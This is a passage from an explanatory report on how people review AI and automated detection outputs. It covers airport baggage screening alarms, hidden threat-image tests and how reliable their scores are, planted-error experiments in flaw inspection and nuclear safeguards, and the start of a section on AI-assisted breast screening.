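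Screeners in the miscue and mixed groups had a miss rate for knives about 8 percentage points higher than screeners in the false-alarm group. The results for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, were less clear because only the mixed group did significantly worse than the false-alarm group.

These effects are statistically small. Setting aside other factors, the type of error accounted for about 5% of the variation in how well screeners found guns and knives, and the comparisons for knives only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02). Huegli and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an 8-point difference matters when the target is a weapon on a plane. The average may also understate the effect of a misplaced alarm, because it includes knives in bags that had no alarm. If misplaced alarms caused the whole difference, detection in the miscue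 group would be about 16 points lower for bags that had one.

It is still uncertain how a wrong frame leads screeners to miss a knife. They may deal with the frame and then stop searching, or they may spend time on it that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag. Response times didn't differ between the groups, so screeners who missed knives weren't just working faster. Huegli and colleagues suggest tracking eye movements to find out.

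They are more confident that complacency, meaning accepting alarms without checking them, was not the cause. Screeners marked the framed area far more often when the alarm was correct than when it was wrong. Those in the miscue group were also better at rejecting wrong alarms than the other two groups, which suggests that they had noticed what kind of mistake their system made. On a questionnaire, screeners in all three groups rated their trust in the system at only about 3 out of 7.

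This is good evidence that the screeners did not follow the frames blindly, but it doesn't show that the frames were harmless. A screener can correctly dismiss the alarm on the cheese and still miss the knife. An agency that checked only whether its reviewers rejected false alarms would record these cases as successes.

The miscue group also had an advantage that real screeners lack, because every alarm it saw was on a bag that contained a threat. A wrong alarm therefore reliably meant that the threat was elsewhere in the bag. At an airport, nearly all wrong alarms are on harmless bags, so a screener who looks elsewhere almost never finds anything. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more damage in real work, where threats are much rarer than in their experiment. However, newer machines that use computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays,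 should produce fewer wrong alarms, both on harmless bags and on bags that contain threats.

### Taking away the power to clear

After all three experiments, the researchers recommended that every bag with an explosives alarm go to secondary search, either because the airport instructs screeners to send it or because the machine diverts it automatically. They also recommended that screeners continue to search every image for guns, knives and bombs. In 2020, Hügli and colleagues recommended clear instructions whenever the positive predictive value is below 0.5, as it is at practically every real checkpoint.

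Under the proposal, screeners could still add a search when the machine had not raised an alarm, but they could no longer cancel a search that an alarm had triggered. This is because screeners are good at finding complete bombs, including many that the machine misses, but poor at confirming alarms on material they can't identify by eye, where a colleague who opens the bag has evidence that they lack.

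Suppose that screeners handled the 70,000 false alarms and 75 true ones in the earlier example as they handled devices inside bags, clearing 92% of the false alarms and 54% of the true ones. They would avoid about 64,000 searches and let about 40 bombs through, or one bomb for every 1,600 searches avoided. No airport would knowingly accept that. But this ratio depends heavily on how common bombs are. If there were one bomb in 100 million bags, screeners would avoid about 16 million searches for each bomb they let through, and an airport could reasonably ask whether it could use the staff better elsewhere.

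The recommendation therefore works only if there are few enough false alarms for secondary search to handle. The simulated machines had false alarm rates of 7% in 2025 and about 10% in the electronics experiment. Both rates exceed the 5% that was manageable in the simulations, even before counting the harmless bags that screeners would refer themselves. Huegli and colleagues expect computed tomography machines to bring the rate to 5% or less. Until an airport has such a machine, automatic referral will require more staff or lead to longer queues.

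The 2025 results also support the recommendation less directly than the earlier ones. Screeners in that experiment found at least 90% of the bombs while they had the power to clear alarms, so the argument for removing that power depends on the results for bare explosives, bombs in electronics and missed knives. For the knives, referral would help only if the second officer opened the bag. If the officer only tested it for traces of explosive and found none, the passenger would get the bag back with the knife inside.

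### Showing screeners only the bags with alarms

Hold baggage, or checked luggage, already goes through a more automated process, in which an explosives detection system examines the bags first and screeners see only those it flags. Their whole job is to resolve these alarms, so what they can see matters a great deal. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) describes an experiment in which 51 hold-baggage screeners judged 256 images, half of which contained bombs. Screeners who could rotate a three-dimensional image and view it in slices found more bombs than those who had two fixed views of the same quality, without raising significantly more false alarms. The benefit was greatest for cluttered bags. The screeners with three-dimensional images took longer over cluttered harmless bags, but none had used such images for hold baggage at work before, so practice might improve their results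 further.

Manufacturers now want to bring this arrangement, known as alarm-only viewing, to cabin baggage. Explosives detection equipment recognises materials, so a screener who saw only explosives alarms would never look for an ordinary knife. Newer AI systems recognise the shapes of guns and knives. A European Commission regulation (2023) permits such software, combined with explosives detection equipment, as one way to screen items carried by people other than passengers.

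In April 2026, the X-ray machine maker Smiths Detection (2026) announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, had certified its system. The company says the system delivers "true alarm-only viewing" and lets operators skip routine image review. ECAC (2026) lists the system as meeting Standard 1, but ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that the evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that national authorities remain responsible for both. Smiths Detection reports that it already has national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

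Standard 1 is also the first of three steps. Daniel (2023), in a trade magazine, explained that each standard would require better detection than the one before and a smaller percentage of random alarms, so that airports could move gradually towards alarm-only viewing. Random alarms send screeners some bags in which the system found nothing. They serve the same purpose as inspecting a random sample of the restaurants that an algorithm rates as safe, although glancing at an image is a weaker check than inspecting a kitchen. Systems at Standard 1 would have to keep the most random alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators can already skip routine review.

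Alarm-only viewing would reverse the division of labour that Huegli and colleagues recommend. Screeners would no longer search most bags themselves, which they did well in the 2025 experiment, and would only judge alarms. With the machine simulated in that experiment, detection of ordinary bombs could not have exceeded 75%, compared with the 90–93% that screeners and the machine achieved together. The loss would be smaller for bombs inside electronics, where screeners added only 5 to 10 percentage points to what the machine could find. A machine that marked 95% of all threats might well do better alone than the simulated machine did with a screener, but the people responsible for it would need other ways to learn about the 5% it missed.

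Alarms may be easier to judge when the system marks guns and knives rather than explosives. A screener can see that a framed object has a blade, but she cannot see whether a brown lump is explosive. The false-reversal rates from the explosives experiments may therefore be too high for these alarms, though a knife seen edge-on would still be hard to identify.

CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment on systems that mark guns and knives to learn how much a correct mark helps, whether screeners do worse when the system misses a threat, and whether they concentrate less with its help. It has promised to share the results once it has analysed the data. If screeners do search less carefully, telling them how the system works may not prevent it. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or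 detailed information about such a system. Those who got the detailed version knew more facts about it but were no better at explaining why it was right about some images and wrong about others, though such a small experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers suggest discussing examples of the system's decisions with screeners or letting them practise with it.

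## Hidden test images in airport screening

Experiments like those above test screeners for an hour or two. To learn how each screener performs in everyday work, many airports run seeded tests using *threat image projection* (TIP), software that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of real passengers' bags.

The software picks 1–4% of bags at random and places a stored threat in each image. Screeners know that this happens but not when. If a screener presses the button to report a threat, a message immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the threat disappears and she examines the real bag again. If it wasn't, the bag goes to secondary search. A message also appears when she misses a test image. Her score is her hit rate, the share of test images she reports.

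Many countries require threat image projection (TIP), according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use it to measure whether screeners are paying attention, and European Union rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold. TIP is also meant to counter the prevalence effect by showing screeners threat images more often.

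### Making threats less rare

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on how people search for rare targets. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. If people miss targets mainly because they are too cautious about reporting them, showing them more targets should reduce misses but may also increase false alarms.

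*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers interrupted this work with ten bursts of 40 images, in which half the bags contained a target and participants learned whether they had been right. With these bursts, participants missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms.

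Chen and Howe tried a similar idea for breast screening, using volunteers who looked for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person did the first reading, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The extra images increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell target discs from the others. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. An airport might still accept more false alarms in return for more detections, because a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary bag search.

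*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding trials that always contained a target helped them find more targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed very rare. In one experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in most of the added trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of this letter improved even when participants got no feedback.

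But in another experiment, the added trials did not help people find a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking suggested this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. Simple letters are very unlike cluttered suitcases, though, and practice with many kinds of weapon might help screeners find weapons in general. If it doesn't, a library of test images will do little to help them find threats that look different from everything in it.

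TIP also inserts far fewer targets than these experiments did. Becker and colleagues' added trials raised the share of trials with a target to at least 25%, while TIP raises the share of images with a target from almost zero to 4% at most. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used 2–5% as their *low* prevalence, so screeners using TIP are still looking for rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that had not. However, those screeners also got feedback and knew someone was recording their mistakes, so seeing more threats may not have caused the improvement.

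### How many tests a score needs

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because one person may get ten easy test images and another ten hard ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined how many images it takes for the luck to even out. They analysed 1,199,838 test events from 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019.

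The *reliability* of a score is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It is 0 if scores are pure chance and 1 if chance plays no part. To estimate it, the researchers randomly split each screener's test images in half and checked how closely the hit rates in the two halves agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

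A longer test is more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here *r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is the ratio of the new test's length to the original's. Psychologists developed the formula for standardised tests, whereas TIP shows each screener different images over several months. The formula still matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured.

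They found that about 100 test images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. With twice as many images, 200, the reliability becomes 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 requires 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.1), or about 3.86, times as many images, which is about 386.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. Many airports probably fall short. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) reports that airports usually assess anyone who has seen at least 20 test images in six months. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, the formula predicts about 0.32 for 20 images, so about two-thirds of the variation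 between scores would be luck.

The number of images needed also grew during the study:

| | July–December 2015 | January–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images needed for a reliability of 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| Test images needed for a reliability of 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| Test images needed for a reliability of 0.9 | 357 | 728 |
| Share of screeners who saw too few for 0.8 | 25% | 82% |
| Share of screeners who saw too few for 0.9 | 52% | 100% |

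The likely cause is a ceiling effect. As the average hit rate rose towards its maximum, screeners' scores bunched together, and luck accounted for a larger share of the small differences that remained. Individual scores had still become more precise. Reliability mainly measures how well a test ranks people, so an airport that only wants to know whether a screener meets a fixed standard should look at the margin of error around her score.

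Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the test images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every threat, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener who stayed all four years and had the average number of tests would have seen about 2,800 test images, enough to see many of the same weapons repeatedly. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

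### Whether the scores predict the detection of real weapons

In a *covert test*, an airport or authority sends someone through the checkpoint with a real prohibited item. Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which the item was in a bag. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests.

Screeners with higher TIP scores did better, even after the researchers allowed for the kind of item and the difficulty of the test. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% better odds of finding the item, which would raise a screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another. The newer study's much larger sample makes the link more convincing, but the correlation is still weak enough that some screeners with good scores could do badly against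 real weapons.

Covert tests alone could not have ranked these screeners, because each screener faced only 2.5 on average. But they can reveal mistakes in bag searches and pat-downs, which TIP cannot. They also give screeners a reason to keep looking when no test message appears. A screener who had seen threats only through TIP might conclude that a bag was safe because no message appeared.

Screeners had higher hit rates on TIP images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons. One suspected reason is that test images can look artificial. A bomb may lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is lined up, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners have said they sometimes spot a test this way, in which case they would get credit for noticing the insertion rather than the threat.

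*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether flaws in how fake threats are inserted into X-ray images make them easier to find, using 83 screeners and 600 images from a large European airport. Badly aligned threats were easier to find, but only about one image in six contained one. The researchers estimated that properly aligning every threat would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because screeners notice the overlap only after finding the threat. The researchers didn't alter the alignment themselves, so these estimates depend on a statistical model of existing images.

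Bags with little clutter inflated the scores much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of these bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Someone smuggling a bomb would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Inserting more threats into cluttered bags would also make the test images look more natural, since 6% of the images with at least medium clutter had visible flaws, compared with 24% of all images.

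A more basic weakness is that TIP scores count only hits, so a screener who reported every bag would score 100%. The airport's software recorded how many ordinary bags screeners had rejected, but many of those contained forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate. Airports can measure both misses and false alarms where screeners work in a separate room and never see the bags, because the software there can show complete stored images, including harmless ones.

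The X-ray machines in the study also had no automatic explosives detection. The scores therefore measure how well screeners search by themselves, not how well they judge a machine's recommendations. To test how well screeners review an alarm system's results, an airport would have to include the system's mistakes in the test images, such as a bomb with no red frame around it.

### Seeded tests for people who review files

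An agency could test the reviewers of AI-drafted inspection reports in the same way, by planting errors in some of the drafts. But these reviewers handle far fewer cases than screeners do. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study saw an average of 345 test images every six months, so they reached 100 in under two months. A reviewer who handles 20 files a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, gets 0.6 tests a day and needs about 167 working days to reach 100. At the same rate, 386 tests would take about 640 working days, or nearly three years, and the agency may well have replaced the AI system by then.

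These figures assume that reviewers differ about as much as screeners do. If they differ more, ranking them will take fewer tests. Planting errors in 10% of the files would cut the wait for 100 tests to 50 working days, but reviewers would then spend a tenth of their time on test files. An extra X-ray image takes seconds, whereas a file may take half an hour.

An agency could identify a reviewer who approves everything much faster than it could rank competent reviewers. If planted errors were equally hard to spot, someone who catches 80% of them would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times. Five tests take little more than eight working days.

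Pooled results also become useful long before individual scores do. Ten reviewers would complete 100 tests in about 17 working days. If they caught 80 of the errors, the team's catch rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. After 67 working days and 400 tests, the margin would be about 4 points, which is precise enough to show whether a new screen layout or a heavier workload had changed the rate substantially.

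Latscha and colleagues used TIP in this way at another European airport, pooling 642,035 test images from 1,482 screeners. Screeners found slightly more threats in a quiet room than beside the X-ray machines. Their hit rate also fell slightly during a session, and fell faster when they had more bags to check. These effects were small compared with the differences between individuals, so they would have been hard to detect without pooling.

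A planted error in a file must also be believable. An inspector would quickly notice a restaurant that doesn't exist, so a better test would change one detail in a copy of a real draft. After the test, the reviewer should get the original to check, just as a screener examines the real bag again. The software must prevent anyone from issuing the altered copy, which could put a false violation on a business's record.

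Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. If an agency planted only invented temperature readings, its reviewers might get better at spotting those and still miss a violation that the draft left out. The agency can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so it would still need blind checks of approved files to find other kinds.

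## Flaw detection and nuclear safeguards: experiments with planted AI errors

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it. An inspector can send ultrasound through a weld and look for echoes from a crack, or pass a coil over the metal to set up small electric currents (eddy currents), which a crack disturbs. Machines now collect these measurements and turn them into images faster than people can read them. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) describes how manufacturers inspect carbon-fibre wing covers for midsize aircraft. A robot scans a cover in about 40 minutes. An inspector then needs about as long to analyse the data if the part is sound, and may need another hour or more if it has flaws.

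Analysts can also miss flaws that the machine has recorded. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes two American cases. At the Palisades plant, a crack in a tube on the reactor vessel head grew for 12 years before anyone noticed a leak. Analysts had repeatedly relied on earlier reports that attributed the signal to the shape of the part. At Shearon Harris, analysts who missed a flaw had worked long hours in cramped, noisy conditions. Neither plant had a second person review the data independently. Neither case involved AI, but the Palisades analysts relied on earlier reports much as a reviewer might rely on an AI recommendation.

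Through nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its staff visit facilities and study surveillance video, satellite images and published photographs. In *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues argue that the amount of video and imagery is growing too fast for people to review without algorithms. They also report that the IAEA's safeguards department has zero tolerance for misses by some of these tools. Since every tool misses something, a person would have to find what it missed.

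Researchers in both fields have tested whether people can do this by planting errors in output that supposedly came from software.

### Trainees checking a flaw report

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied how people check the results of software that evaluates eddy-current images. Engineers had developed such software for the welds of canisters meant to hold spent nuclear fuel permanently. The software lists the flaws it finds, with their locations and sizes, and an inspector checks the list and signs the report.

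Seventy trainees in materials inspection took part, and Bertović analysed the results from 68. After half an hour of training, each trainee received seven weld images that contained 36 real flaws, along with the supposed software report. The report described 31 of the flaws correctly, gave the wrong size for two, omitted three and listed two that didn't exist.

| Planted error | Number in the report | Average number that trainees accepted | Error-catch rate |
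|---|---|---|---|
| Missing flaw | 3 | 1.75 | 42% |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 52% |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 | 47% |
| All errors | 7 | 3.79 | 46% |

Every trainee accepted at least one error, and on average they accepted slightly more than half. They also changed some correct results, deleting only about 1% of the 31 flaws that the report described correctly but replacing about 11% of the correct sizes with wrong ones. Seven in ten trainees replaced at least one correct size.

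The trainees' review therefore improved detection but made the sizes less accurate. They missed an average of two flaws, compared with three in the original report, but the share of correct sizes fell from 94% to 86%. Of the 33 real flaws in the report, 31 had the correct size and two had the wrong one. Under the break-even condition, trainees needed to reverse wrong sizes at more than 15.5 times the rate at which they reversed correct ones, but they did so at a little under 5 times the rate. Sizing errors matter because the size of a flaw helps determine whether a part is safe to use.

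The experiment's set-up may have caused some of these sizing errors. Trainees had to follow a rule about which pixels belonged to a flaw and enter a brightness value in a spreadsheet, which calculated a separate threshold for each flaw. Anyone who misunderstood the rule or used the wrong cell would have got the wrong size. Bertović considers this a more likely explanation than distrust of the software, and notes that inspectors would set the threshold differently in practice.

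Another of her experiments also suggests that measuring flaws was difficult in itself. Fifty-five people, most of them trainees, checked a report on ultrasonic images, supposedly written by a human colleague. The report contained 13 errors. The checkers reduced the numbers of missed flaws and false alarms, but on average their results contained as many sizing errors as the original report.

### Who caught the errors

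Bertović recorded what trainees did on screen and analysed 44 of the recordings. Only 57% of these trainees zoomed in on every flaw, and only 39% measured every flaw, although the instructions required both. Those who overlooked at least two of the three missing flaws had taken fewer measurements than the others and had zoomed in much less often, by about 1.6 standard deviations.

Trainees who accepted at least two of the four wrong sizes and false alarms also zoomed in less often, but did not clearly differ from the others in how often they measured. Bertović suggests that some may have measured a flaw and then trusted the report over their own result or missed the contradiction. If so, a log of completed checks would not show whether a reviewer had used her findings.

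These are correlations, and a trainee who understood the task poorly might both check less and recognise fewer errors. In another correlation, trainees who noticed a software error early accepted an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, while those who noticed one later accepted 4.1. Noticing an error early may have made trainees more suspicious, but good checkers would also tend to notice their first error sooner and find more errors overall.

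Personality may also play a part. Trainees who scored low on a questionnaire about willingness to take risks accepted an average of 2.4 of the four wrong sizes and false alarms, compared with 1.7 for those who scored high. Cautious people may feel safer agreeing with the software than contradicting it.

Half of the trainees had read beforehand that the software was almost always correct, and the other half that it was not always correct. Both groups rated its performance about the same afterwards. A system's reputation may still matter in other cases, since the first planted error here came no later than the tenth flaw and trainees could soon form their own opinion.

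The trainees had never evaluated this kind of data before, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of qualified inspectors. Bertović argues that experience is no guarantee against such errors, citing research in which more experienced pilots relied more heavily on automated cues. Her trainees also had much more reason to expect errors than an inspector might have. Almost a fifth of the task involved software errors, and the welds had unusually many flaws, which engineers had made deliberately to develop inspection methods.

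The experiment also had no group that worked without the software. Some trainees would surely have missed the same flaws on their own, so we can't attribute all the accepted errors to automation bias.

### Searching for letters with simulated AI

Sandia National Laboratories, a research centre funded by the US government, compared people who had help with people who had none. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes two search tasks in which boxes on the screen supposedly showed what an AI model had found. Most participants were members of the public on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, and none of the groups described consisted of working safeguards inspectors. The paper doesn't say how many people took part.

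In the first task, participants decided whether a picture contained a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars, which the researchers called Ls. Without any boxes, participants were right 79% of the time. They were right for 90% of the pictures without a T but only 72% of those with one.

In the first experiment with boxes, the simulated model was right in between 50% and 95% of cases and made three types of error:

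- A false alarm was a box around an L in a picture without a T.
- A miss was a T with no box in the picture.
- A misplaced mark was a box around an L when there was a T elsewhere in the picture.

Participants' overall accuracy rose with the model's accuracy, and even a model that was right only half the time helped them do better than people working alone, plausibly because a correct box saves a search and a false one takes only a glance to check. Their accuracy should also be compared with the model's own. Participants with the 50% model were right more than 79% of the time, clearly better than the model. With the 95% model, someone who agreed with every output without looking would have been right about 95% of the time, so high accuracy with a good model doesn't show that human review added anything.

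Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) report in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that false alarms made participants less accurate than people without help only when the model was at its most accurate. Misses and misplaced marks made them less accurate across the range of models. Participants who saw the model's boxes often missed more than half of the Ts that the model had not marked correctly, whereas people without boxes missed 28% of all Ts.

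As the model became more accurate, participants noticed fewer of its errors and answered faster, though the paper doesn't give the times. In another experiment with the same letters, the model's errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Participants again became worse at noticing errors as the model improved, so the effect did not depend on watching for more than one kind of error.

### Cooling towers and expertise

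The other task was closer to safeguards work. Participants looked at photographs of real structures and decided whether any showed the wide, curved type of cooling tower seen at many nuclear power plants. Other photographs showed chimneys, windmills or plumes of steam. Some participants saw boxes from a simulated model that was right 80% of the time, and others saw no boxes.

The researchers also recruited a few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia and compared them with the online participants, whom they called novices. Both groups did better when the boxes were correct. When the model was wrong, novices did worse than novices who had no help, but the experts did no worse than they had without help.

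| Type of AI error | Letters | Cooling towers, novices | Cooling towers, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Harmful only with the most accurate model | Harmful | No clear harm |
| Miss | Harmful across the range of models | Harmful | No clear harm |
| Misplaced mark | Harmful across the range of models | Less harmful than with letters | No separate result |

The expert result is encouraging, but a study of a handful of people could easily miss a moderate effect. The experts were also judging objects they knew well. Gastelum and colleagues warn that safeguards staff sometimes have to assess unfamiliar equipment, and may then behave more like novices. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the project's final report by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, adds that novices relied on the model more than experts did for the hardest photographs.

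Misplaced marks probably seemed less harmful in the tower task because of how the researchers scored it. Participants only had to say whether a picture contained a tower. If a novice mistook a boxed chimney for a cooling tower and answered yes, she would be right whenever the picture had a real tower elsewhere. In the letter task, people could see that the boxed shape was an L, and some then answered no without finding the T. An inspector who has to report where something is would get no credit for the novice's lucky answer.

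### False alarms are easier to catch, if people recognise the object

The letter experiments suggest that people recover from false alarms much better than from misses. They can reject a false alarm by looking inside the box, but to find something the model missed, they have to search the whole picture with no mark to prompt them. A misplaced mark requires them to do both, rejecting the box and then searching the rest of the picture. Airport screeners who saw misplaced alarms had the same difficulty finding knives.

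But false alarms are easy to catch only when the reviewer can recognise what the system has marked. Novices did not always know what a cooling tower looked like and sometimes accepted a mark on the wrong structure. Bertović's trainees caught false alarms about as often as they caught flaws the system had missed (47% and 42%). Their images included bright patches from screws and other features that the trainees had learned to ignore, so a beginner could not always tell by looking whether a mark was a flaw.

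Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting models to miss fewer objects, even if they give more false alarms. They expect a safeguards analyst who is unsure about a marked object to ask a colleague, who can dismiss a false alarm, but they expect nobody to ask about an object the model has not marked. This is good advice where objects are easy to recognise and alarms are few enough to check.

Tolerating false alarms is riskier when real targets are rare. The average scores in the letter task imply that more than half of the pictures contained a T, so participants had good reason to take a box seriously. At airports, where nearly all explosives alarms are false, screeners also dismiss many of the true ones. Gastelum and colleagues acknowledge that people may start to ignore a model that raises too many false alarms, but their experiments can't show how many would be too many in safeguards work.

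### Searching patterns and feedback

If people miss unmarked objects because they stop searching, it helps to know where they look. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) recorded biometric and behavioural data while participants inspected a simulated bridge by drone, either without AI or with an AI system that was 80% accurate.

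Vigilance, mental effort, gaze patterns and the efficiency of visual scanning were related to performance in both conditions. Dalilian and Nembhard also identified scanning and gaze patterns that went with a higher chance of missing something in each condition, and suggest that inspectors could use this to improve. Another experiment would be needed to test that suggestion. Inspectors may scan poorly because they don't know what damage looks like, in which case teaching them to move their eyes differently would do little good.

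Inspectors also have few chances to learn from their mistakes, because they seldom find out whether they missed a flaw. In Finland, Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues tried giving them immediate feedback (*Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, 2017). The researchers scanned a steel weld that contained three real cracks, removed the crack signals from the data and reinserted them at random places. They also varied the signals' strength to imitate cracks of other sizes. Inspectors then looked for cracks in sets of 150 images, many of which contained none.

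Nine people on a course for the highest grade of flaw inspector took part, and all took a first test without feedback. For the rest of the week, one group continued without feedback, while the other saw its hits, misses and false calls after each image. The researchers excluded one person who made 1,290 false calls, which left four in each group.

They measured skill by the smallest crack size that, with 95% confidence, a person would detect at least 90% of the time. A simple computer rule that flagged any signal stronger than the background noise achieved 3.75 mm. Most participants beat this on their first attempt. By the end of the week, three of the four people who received feedback had improved substantially. The fourth found more small cracks but still missed some large ones, so her overall score did not improve.

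The result is promising, but extra practice could account for some of the improvement. The four people who received feedback completed three or four full tests each, while three of the others completed only one and the fourth completed two. Participants also lost nothing by making false calls, so they had little reason to be selective. Because they searched without AI, it is uncertain whether the same feedback would make them better at noticing a model's mistakes.

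### Giving people only the disagreements

Tunukovic and colleagues, at the University of Strathclyde and the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, propose dividing the analysis so that people see only the difficult cases. They tested the models on two carbon-fibre samples with 36 artificial flaws, but did not test any human reviewers. Their scheme includes three levels at which people and models share the work:

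- **Operator assistance:** the inspector reviews all the data, with suggestions from the models, and makes every decision.
- **Partial automation:** two models analyse different views of the part. The system accepts a flaw when both models mark it, and sends the inspector only the places where they disagree.
- **High automation:** a third, slower model settles the disagreements, while the inspector supervises and can step in.

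One of the first two models found all 36 flaws and raised four false alarms. The other missed three flaws and raised seven false alarms. Both marked the same 33 flaws, which left 14 disagreements for the inspector at the partial level, of which three were real flaws and 11 were false alarms. With the third model, the system found all 36 flaws without false alarms and took 94 seconds for one sample and 57 seconds for the other.

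The models did well, but the results for partial automation depend on an inspector's judgement, and no inspector took part. The paper lists no missed flaws at that level, which assumes that the inspector would recognise all three real flaws among the 14 disagreements. She might, since she would only have to judge marked places, not search the whole scan. But Bertović's trainees accepted about half of the false alarms they saw, so an agency would need to test its own inspectors before relying on this step.

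The paper rates the risk of operator assistance as low and the risk of partial automation as medium, based on judgement rather than measurement. Tunukovic and colleagues recognise that inspectors may rely too much on the models even when supposed to review everything. They cite Bertović's findings and her recommendation that training cover how such tools can fail.

At the partial level, nobody would check for a flaw that both models had missed. At least one model found each of the 36 flaws, but such a small sample can't rule out that both would miss as many as about 8% of flaws. The flaws were plastic inserts of known size and shape. Natural flaws such as porosity (tiny holes in the material) may be harder to detect, and Tunukovic and colleagues plan to test more types.

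The two models may also miss the same flaws. Before either one processes the data, the same program removes the strong echo from the far side of the part, and it could remove part of a flaw's signal too. Two of the three flaws that one model missed were close to the far side, although the other model found them. At the assistance level, an inspector who looked at the original scan might see a flaw that both models had missed. The Sandia results suggest that she would often overlook it, because nothing on the screen would mark its location.

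## Breast cancer screening: the strongest trials of people reading with AI

Most participants in the experiments on flaw detection and safeguards were trainees or volunteers working on test material. Two large studies of breast cancer screening have compared doctors who read scans with AI and doctors who read them without it during routine work. The scans came from more than 560,000 women.

Breast cancer screening has much in common with inspection. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, look at hundreds of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) a week and find cancer in about 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women. If a scan looks suspicious, they *recall* the woman for further tests, and most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. Screening programmes also follow detailed quality rules. European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every scan,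 and a binding national guideline requires it in Germany. There, the two radiologists work independently. If either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist sees the first one's decision, so the second opinion is less independent.

Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses, which most inspection agencies never do. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers were not visible on the earlier scans, but radiologists who re-examine those scans find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson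 and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

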